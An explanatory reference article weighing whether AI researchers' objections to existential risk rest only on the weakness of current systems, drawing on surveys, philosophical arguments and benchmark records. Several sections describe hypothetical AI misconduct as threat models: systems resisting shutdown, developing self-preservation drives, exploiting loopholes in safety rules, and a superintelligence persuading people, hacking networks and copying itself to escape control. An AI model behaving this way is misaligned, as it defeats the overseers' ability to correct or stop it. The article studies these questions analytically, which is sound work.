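# Do AI researchers' objections to AI risk rest only on the weakness of current systems? The stronger counterarguments and how they compare with forecasts

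## The risk argument and the kinds of objection to it

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or leave people permanently without control of their own future. The argument is about superhuman AI, meaning a system that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in one field only. People who accept the argument often complain that its critics have a single reply, namely that today's systems still make foolish mistakes. To judge that complaint one needs the argument laid out in parts, since a critic can reject it at several places. It has four premises:

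1. Superhuman AI will arrive soon, within years or a few decades.
2. AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems, and progress will then run away.
3. Such systems may pursue aims that people did not intend.
4. People could not then correct them.

The danger comes from premises 3 and 4, and premise 1 makes it urgent. Premise 2 mostly makes premise 4 easier to believe, for reasons the philosopher Toby Ord gives in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He expects automated research to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. One AI system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that intermediate models do, and a developer with a lead of a few months might end up far ahead of its rivals.

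AI could also be dangerous without runaway self-improvement. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the case for existential risk ("x-risk") in three steps before criticising it: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and such systems could take control of the future. Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, writes that they could take control quickly, perhaps through runaway self-improvement, or gradually, by gathering more power and resources than people do.

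### The intelligence explosion, from Good to the present

The idea of runaway progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The classic statement is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it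 is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations leave out this condition, which already contains premises 3 and 4. Good was not a pessimist, though, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a full argument about risk on this sketch. He treats the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. While people do all the designing, optimisation power depends on how many of them are working and how good they are. Once the system contributes to its own design, optimisation power grows as the system improves. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher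 David Thorstad, a critic, explains that this gives only exponential growth if recalcitrance is constant, and that Bostrom reaches an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. On that assumption, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months. Bostrom concludes that one project would probably pull far enough ahead to dominate the world. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a brilliant system may pursue something worthless to people. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gather resources and resist interference.

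People who build AI systems now make a version of this argument. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in a paper that asks governments to oversee the automation of AI research. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz among the authors, all signing in a personal capacity. According to a summary from the research centre GovAI, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Developers can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more workers, and this workforce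 would grow as it built better successors. In his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement.

InfoCom also lists obstacles that could stop an explosion: limits on computing hardware, the difficulty of automating all of research, and diminishing returns. Both sides therefore recognize some of the strongest objections to premise 2, but they disagree about how large these obstacles are.

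Recursive self-improvement is often confused with an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last, compressing years of progress into months or less. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" even where people still do almost all of the work, or where the gains soon fade. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If the company's figures are right, they are good evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun, but they do not show whether each round of progress will come faster than the last.

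### How developers make and use current systems

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems run on artificial neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set these numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in both stages.

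After training, the numbers normally stay fixed, and the developer runs many copies of the finished model. Inference compute is the calculation a trained model uses for each task. A model that writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers uses more of it and often answers better. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A high score is evidence about those tasks, but people disagree about how well it predicts performance on ordinary work.

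A developer can improve a model by spending more on training, spending more on inference, or finding better algorithms and data. Automated researchers could work on algorithms without waiting for more chips, so most of the debate about runaway AI progress concerns software.

### Four kinds of objection

The sorting below is this reference's own. Critics do not use these labels, and one critic may raise several of the objections together.

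| Objection | What the critic claims | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Present-weakness objection | Current systems fail at some task, so the risk is remote | 1 (superhuman AI soon) |
| Method-limit objection | The present way of building AI cannot reach general human ability, however far developers scale it | 1 (superhuman AI soon) |
| Growth objection | Progress will slow, or will not feed on itself, because inputs run short or returns diminish | 2 (runaway progress); also 1, if the slowdown comes early |
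| Impact objection | Superhuman ability would not quickly turn into power, harm or economic change | 4 (people could not correct it) |

Some objections question premise 3, as Grace does when she doubts that useful AI systems need dangerous aims. These are most similar to the impact objection, because both accept that AI systems could have the relevant abilities but deny that harm would follow.

Fixing every fault that users now notice in AI systems would answer only one of the four kinds of objection, the objection that current systems are too weak. If next year's model can do a task that a critic says today's models fail at, the critic has to name another task or give up the point.

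A method-limit objection is much narrower than the claim older critics made. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied, each on different grounds, that a conventional computer could match the human mind. The philosopher David Chalmers can reply without refuting them. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) points out that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a conventional computer program. Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain may be a mechanism of some other kind, and engineers might then build one of that kind. The same reply limits the force of objections to present-day models. Proof that language models cannot reach human ability would defeat premise 1 only until someone found a better method, and premises 2 to 4 would still apply to that method.

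Chalmers defends the explosion argument, but he draws a distinction that is useful for the impact objection. An increase in the ability to design AI systems can lead to further increases in that same ability. Most of the other capacities people worry about, such as making weapons or taking over the world, don't grow this way and would explode only to the extent that they rise with design ability. Chalmers thinks this link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he calls it a substantive question in every case. A critic can therefore accept that there would be an explosion in the ability to write software and still ask how it would affect the balance of power.

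### "Far off" and "no runaway" are separate claims

The claim that superhuman AI is a long way off is separate from the claim that there will be no intelligence explosion, though the two are easy to confuse. Serious writers have held each without the other.

Chalmers accepted the first and rejected the second. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He thought the obstacle was that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Yet he argued that, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevented it, human-level AI would lead to greater-than-human AI within decades, and within further decades to systems as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

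Thorstad holds nearly the reverse combination of views. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. Better chatbots cannot refute this kind of objection, because it already allows for them.

The two philosophers disagree about what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers lists three ways it could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in one generation is followed by 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be only about a fifth, so there would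 be no explosion even though every generation improved on the last. Whether AI research follows this pattern is an empirical question about returns to research, which logic alone cannot settle.

Someone can reject a runaway and still expect fast progress. Thorstad calculates that a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty, which he considers too slow for the explosion that Bostrom and others describe. Most governments would still consider it fast. If premise 2 is false, the change is not sudden, so rivals have time to catch up and society has time to react. Anyone who still predicts catastrophe must then explain how an AI system would come to dominate the world while others are watching. Thorstad thinks this explanation is still missing. It is fair to ask for one, but the question concerns premise 4, and facts about growth rates don't answer it.

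### What present failures can and cannot support

The dispute over whether critics have an objection beyond the weakness of current systems is about the inference from "AI systems cannot do this task today" to "AI systems will not do it soon." The second claim is a forecast, so a critic who infers it from the first needs a further premise, either about why the task is hard or about how fast AI systems are improving at it.

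A critic might see a model fail at a programming job that takes a skilled person a week and conclude that automated AI research is far off. The failure alone gives little support to that conclusion. It would be good evidence for a method-limit objection if the model failed because it could not retain what it had worked out earlier in the job, this followed from how developers build such models, and nobody had a workable remedy. But if the best model a year ago could manage an hour's work and the best one now manages a day's, the same failure looks like a stage in continuing progress.

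When a researcher says in an interview that current systems cannot plan or learn from experience, the strength of the objection depends on whether the researcher has a reason to think the fault will last. Short quotations often leave such reasons out, so it would be unfair to assume that the researcher has none, and just as careless to supply one.

People who forecast danger from AI must also argue that it will keep improving quickly, because its rapid improvement so far does not by itself show that it will. Thorstad gives population growth as a cautionary example. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth to predict an infinite population in 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that the population will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

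## What AI researchers say when asked

Some AI researchers dismiss the risk because today's systems are weak. Many others give reasons that would still apply however much those systems improved, often about what goals AI systems will have and whether people can control them. Exact proportions are hard to give because the surveys mostly record what researchers believe and seldom why.

### Reasons given in conversation

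The closest look at researchers' reasons for their views comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Gates asked them when advanced AI would arrive, then presented two arguments for AI risk. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

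Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that people would eventually build advanced AI, a term Gates did not define strictly. Within that group, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% were very unsure (some gave more than one answer). A further 22% of the whole sample thought it would never happen, most commonly because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Of everything said in the interviews, this reason comes closest to the objection that current systems are weak. Nine of the 30 people who said "never" at any point later gave a date in the same conversation.

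The researchers in the sample disagreed about both arguments for danger. Those who rejected the first said that developers would solve such problems as part of their normal work, or that tests would catch faults before release. Some pointed out that people also fail to do what others intend, and society copes. Against the shutdown argument, they most often replied that nobody would design an objective that rewarded resisting shutdown, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Seventeen worried more about people misusing AI than about AI with aims of its own. None of these replies depends on AI staying weak. For example, trust in pre-release testing rests on a claim about engineering practice, and although a smarter model could make testing harder, that wouldn't show that testing must fail.

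Gates chose the questions, so the interviews don't reveal which objections researchers would have raised unprompted. The interviews also took place months before the release of ChatGPT, so the dates researchers gave then are a poor guide to what they would say now. The weakness of current systems did come up in another form, when some researchers who had no interest in working on safety said they would first need to see examples of the danger in those systems.

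### How common the beliefs are

Another approach is to turn the objections into statements and ask people whether they agree, as Field did in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field took 42 of the Gates interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and wrote nine statements from them. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

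Several statements mention artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Field set the bar higher and defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the results for seven of the nine statements:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Premise it concerns |
|---|---|---|
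| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1 (superhuman AI soon) |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 1 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3 (unintended aims) |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 4 (people could not correct them) |
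| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | No single premise |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | No single premise |

Only the first statement could rest solely on the weakness of current systems, and Field did not ask the 42% who agreed with it why they thought AGI was so far away. The written comments suggest that the reasons vary widely. One respondent raised a present-weakness objection, that language models lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. Another raised a method-limit objection, doubting that neural networks could ever produce AGI. A third raised a growth objection, arguing against extrapolation because extending the past shrinking of transistors far enough would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. A fourth expected slow damage to society, for example through fake news and inequality,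 but no rogue AI.

The last two rows of the table add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Not everyone who calls the risk overstated dismisses it.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view tended to agree that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and gave more weight to catastrophic risk. The two groups differ mainly over premises 3 and 4, on which a list of chatbots' errors has little bearing.

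The sample only weakly supports exact percentages. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They agreed much less than the other groups that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

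### Doubt that scaling will be enough

A larger survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, covered 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot reported that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

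The question was whether current approaches would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive by any route or whether someone would soon find what is missing. People often quote the figure as if three quarters of researchers had said that AGI is far off, but a researcher who expects AGI within ten years, after one new idea, could give the same answer as one who never expects it. The question also didn't cover systems that fall short of AGI but could still do much of the work of AI research, and premise 2 initially requires only such systems. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. More training compute certainly does, but respondents may have disagreed about new kinds of reinforcement learning, or about models that reason for longer before they answer.

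The percentage may not refer to all 475 people either. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Only a little over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about AI with a physical body.

Answers elsewhere in the survey suggest a reason for the doubt. To reason at a human level, 61.8% of respondents said, a system would have to consist at least half of symbolic methods, meaning programs that apply explicit rules and logic. This view concerns what intelligence requires, so it belongs with the method-limit objection. Better scores from the next language model would not directly refute it, but a model that reasoned at a human level without symbolic methods would.

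A researcher can doubt that scaling will work and still fear the AI that some other method produces. Fortune (2025) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. He also puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the AAAI report, is just as critical of the money going into scaling, yet he is among the best-known researchers warning that AI could escape human control.

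In a post on the forum LessWrong, van der Weij notes that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. But according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, most either opposed halting AGI research until methods of full control exist or thought that nobody could enforce a halt.

### Catalogues compiled by opponents

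The longest lists of objections come from people who reject them. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, names 35 and answers nearly all of them, usually in a few sentences. He is a computer scientist who, according to Field, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and he compares denial of AI risk with denial of climate change. His own six headings, such as "priorities" and "ethical", don't separate objections by the premise they attack. Sorted by the four kinds of objection, with some judgement calls, the entries divide like this:

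| Kind of objection | Entries in Yampolskiy's list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Present-weakness | Superintelligence is too far off; today's "AI" is only statistics; AI cannot generate novel plans | 3 |
| Method-limit | There is no obvious path from current AI to AGI; superintelligence is impossible | 2 |
| Growth | The takeoff will be gradual, which leaves time to prepare; self-improvement is impossible | 2 |
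| Impact, including doubts about harmful aims | People can turn AI off or reprogram it; AI has no body; AI can remain a tool; drives for self-preservation have to be programmed in; superintelligence will be benevolent; eight others | 14 |
| None of these | Other problems matter more; safety research is premature; most AI researchers are not worried; eleven others | 14 |

Only three of the 35 arguments in Yampolskiy's catalogue depend on the weakness of current systems, and one of those, "too far off," counts only if that weakness is the reason given. More than twice as many concern control and motives. But the catalogue doesn't show how many people hold each argument, and Yampolskiy drew them from a mixed group of commentators that, he complains, includes web developers and psychologists.

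His weakest replies are to the strongest objections. Against the claim that self-improvement will run into fundamental limits, he answers that such limits do not matter if they lie above human ability. That addresses a fixed limit but not diminishing returns, which could set in long before any limit is near. He leaves for future work the objections that intelligence is only one factor in progress and that cost will constrain machines that imitate human thinking. Both deserved an answer more than some of the objections he did discuss, such as the claim that AI without a body can't hurt anyone.

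A longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), groups objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are wrong. Headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" cover quite different kinds of claims. The complaint that computers beat people at chess by brute force, without general understanding, is about the weakness of existing systems. Erik Larson's view that researchers are neglecting the basic work AGI would need is a method-limit objection. Another critic raises a growth objection. On this view, current systems are fairly simple mathematical objects that improve mainly through more data, so they seem unlikely to lead to recursive self-improvement. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that some new development could produce a self-improving system without warning. That this is possible doesn't show how likely it is.

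The same pages contain two good impact objections from researchers. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, argues that massive superhuman intelligence would require changes in the social and physical fabric of society, and that these take time. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, put the chance that things go well by default at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that they don't. He expects AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could threaten extinction, and developers to learn from those failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that even a gradual takeoff might last only ten or twenty years, and that nobody knows in advance how a system will fail.

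### Replies to the common objections

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has repeatedly debated AI risk with LeCun. He responds to several objections in his essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from about mid-2024. Some people say that a language model only predicts the next word, or lacks true intelligence. He replies that the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals, however it works inside. Others think AGI is decades away. He concedes that closing the remaining gaps may take new breakthroughs, and suggests that the missing step might be to combine a language model's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. But he notes that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, had not expected abilities like ChatGPT's for decades. He also argues that laws and treaties may take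 decades, so waiting for certainty about when AGI will arrive would leave no time to prepare.

Bengio answers the objection that current AI is weak by saying it is misleading to talk as though AI will stay at its current level. He writes that progress could stall and that AGI could take decades, but he argues that because the possible harm is so large, people who say there is nothing to worry about need very strong evidence. A critic with a sound objection about growth could accept all this, support some precautions, and still think an intelligence explosion improbable.

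On premise 2, Bengio makes the stronger claim that AI need not match every human ability, as long as it matches the best human AI researchers. The developer could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, he argues, and might get from AGI to something far beyond it within months. The number of copies is plausible enough, but critics who raise growth objections dispute that so many extra researchers would speed up progress in proportion, and Bengio gives no estimate of returns to research.

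He has a more detailed answer to the researchers who told Gates that developers would not build an AI system with dangerous aims. Suppose a company gives a system a goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach the goal while respecting every reading of the rule, there is no problem. If it can't, its search for a way to reach the goal is likely to turn up a reading that keeps to the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose, much as lawyers find loopholes in a tax code. Better intentions would not remove the difficulty, because nobody knows how to write down completely what is unacceptable. The argument shows why good design is hard, but not that a loophole would lead to catastrophe before anyone noticed.

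In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), philosophers set out three arguments premise by premise. One of them, the checkpoints argument, concerns whether people would notice the danger in time. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down. They could intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts the argument more briefly, saying that people should not build a doomsday computer in the first place.

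Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints come too late. A system that surpasses people in nearly every field could persuade them, hack into networks and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. The decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger beforehand and cooperate. No leading developer joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation where Uuk works. Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining superintelligence to include the powers of persuasion and planning that would defeat human control. Critics can fairly ask whether the first system to surpass people at research would have all those powers.

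According to the human frailty argument, AI can be dangerous, but the danger comes from human failings such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation. Its proponents conclude that society has little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers, because it already has good reasons to reduce these failings. Swoboda and colleagues reject this conclusion because people may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter. They also doubt that human failings are always to blame, since researchers working separately could each act sensibly and their combined work could still be dangerous. A defender could call this a collective failing, but then every harm from technology would count as human frailty, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do.

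According to the distraction argument, made by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version in which such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and leads companies and politicians to focus on future systems. They find little evidence for these effects. ChatGPT better explains the surge of investment, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. They allow that some trade-offs exist. But people could fully accept the distraction argument and still believe that AI may kill everyone, because the argument is compatible with all four premises.

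Swoboda and colleagues chose these arguments because they judged them the most popular in the media. They did not include diminishing returns or the limits of the present method. Anyone who knows the critics' case only from newspapers probably thinks it is weaker than it is.

### Unfamiliarity and the memory of past hype

The field's history also gave researchers reasons to avoid the subject. According to the AAAI report, AI went through several "winters" after promising too much, and other computer scientists often regarded it with suspicion. Even many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. In 2009 an earlier AAAI panel, which Yampolskiy quotes, said it was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and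 a large-scale loss of control. When a journalist for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* asked researchers whether AI was dangerous, the common theme in their answers was timing. Bengio, who was among them, spoke mostly about the present and did not rule out later danger.

This history helps explain why a researcher might refuse to discuss superhuman AI at all, but it cannot show that the refusal is a mistake. Researchers came to distrust forecasts because earlier ones failed. Yampolskiy adds a less flattering explanation, that people whose careers depend on AI have a motive not to see its dangers. Some such bias is likely, but employees of AI companies also sign warnings about extinction, and people who work on AI safety have careers that depend on the danger being real.

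Field proposes that unfamiliarity explains much of the doubt. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the theses in Bostrom's argument. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents less familiar with instrumental convergence tended more to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23 in size, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Doubt could also cause the unfamiliarity, since researchers who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to learn the terms.

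Of the researchers Gates interviewed, 76% had already heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. A commenter on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* thought that many in the field knew the arguments well and held more nuanced views than safety advocates supposed. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% reported that the discussion had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

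Field gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance. Reading one short text is a weak test of how real familiarity with the arguments would affect concern, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

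## The objection that current systems are weak, and its record

Nobody can yet check most of the objections that researchers raised in the surveys. The present-weakness objection is different, because a critic who names a task that AI systems cannot do gives everyone else something to try on next year's models. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. The best current systems cannot do a certain task.
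2. A system would need the ability behind that task before it could threaten anyone.
3. Nothing that developers do in the near future will give their systems that ability.

Critics usually state step 1 and leave the other two unsaid. Step 3 is the forecast and needs its own reasons. Step 2 deserves more attention than it gets, because a model that miscounts the people in a photograph may still be able to break into a computer network. The critic therefore has to explain why the failure matters for danger. The best version of the objection would name an ability that a dangerous system needs, show that AI systems have not gained it while improving at much else, and explain why.

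### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known example comes from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Early in 2015 he told a reporter that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the same interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said evil AI might be hundreds of years away, maybe thousands. He repeated the comparison in March 2016 (Fortune, 2016) and again a year later (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

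Ng gave two reasons that people who repeat the line tend to leave out. First, he wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for every training example. The supply of labelled data therefore limited what the method could do. Second, he told Splinter that translation programs had been trained on more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

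Developers got round the first limit within a few years, because pretraining needs no labels. In the same article, Ng had listed learning from unlabelled data as a promising direction and added that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. If so, he had no basis for putting the danger centuries away.

The second weakness remains, since language models still need far more text than a person does. They now translate well anyway, because developers could supply more text and more computation. Ng correctly identified a lasting difference between machines and people, but it did not keep machines from gaining the ability he had in mind. The objection often fails in this way, and this error is harder to guard against than not knowing what is coming.

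### Three predictions about language and reasoning

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI, once joked that it was hard to believe AI would take over the world when it couldn't work out what "it" refers to in a sentence. He meant puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", which require some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of such puzzles right, little better than guessing. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, got close to 90%. Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, repeated the joke in a 2021 essay and argued that programs had learned to pass the test without understanding the sentences. She may be right, but the joke relied on programs failing the test.

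Yann LeCun made a bolder claim on a podcast in January 2022. He said that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. GPT-4 came out 14 months later and could answer questions of this kind. LeCun's claim was better than a bare list of errors because he gave a reason for it, but the reason was wrong because ordinary writing contains enough scattered information about how objects behave for a model to learn it. His wider doubts about language models do not depend on this example.

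Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, took more of a risk. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
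- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The deadline has not arrived. The prediction about proofs looks the most fragile, since *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) already refers to AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluids. That is still some way from handling arbitrary proofs. The prediction about the cook looks safest, since robots still struggle in unstructured environments, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

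These examples don't show how often such predictions fail, because people remember the ones that turned out wrong, and nobody has collected all the claims researchers made about what models couldn't do. The examples do show that a model's failure at one task can support few conclusions, even when an expert picks the task.

### How quickly the hard tests fell

Test designers have had a similar experience. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, with 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, and eight over two runs. The result invites suspicion because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 problems in use, but five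 of the eight its model solved were among the 20 that Epoch withholds from the company.

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the benchmark, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Vellum, a software company, quotes these figures from OpenAI's own table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the model's score to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated.

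The problem set changed in between. According to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems across all tiers in June 2026 and removed twelve, leaving 43 in Tier 4. Models' scores generally rose, probably because correct solutions had been marked wrong against faulty answer keys, while their ranking stayed much the same. The 5% was therefore too low, but not by enough to explain the rise. The revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, and the best model at launch had solved every faulty problem without getting credit, its true score would still have been under half.

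Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues presented it in January 2025, in *Humanity's Last Exam*, as a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Early scores included 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for OpenAI's o1, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. In late November 2026 the best score was 54.8%, with a margin of about two points, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale Labs is the research arm of Scale AI, a data company that created the exam with the Center for AI Safety.

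The comparison is cleaner here. The organisers fixed the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025, after removing errors and questions that a web search could answer, and they report that this hardly changed scores. A rolling version with some harder questions has also been available since September 2026. Many testers are moving to HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions on which the top score is 60.6%, according to Scale Labs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test. A perfect model would not get 100% on the original, because some of its questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers.

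Early scores on the exam were bound to be low because the organisers considered only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, about 13,000 of the more than 70,000 submitted. Questions chosen this way make any model look weak at first, and part of the later rise in scores comes from newer models failing on different questions. Most lists of AI errors, whether critics or developers compile them, have the same bias. There will always be some such list, and its existence doesn't show how fast models are overcoming the errors on it.

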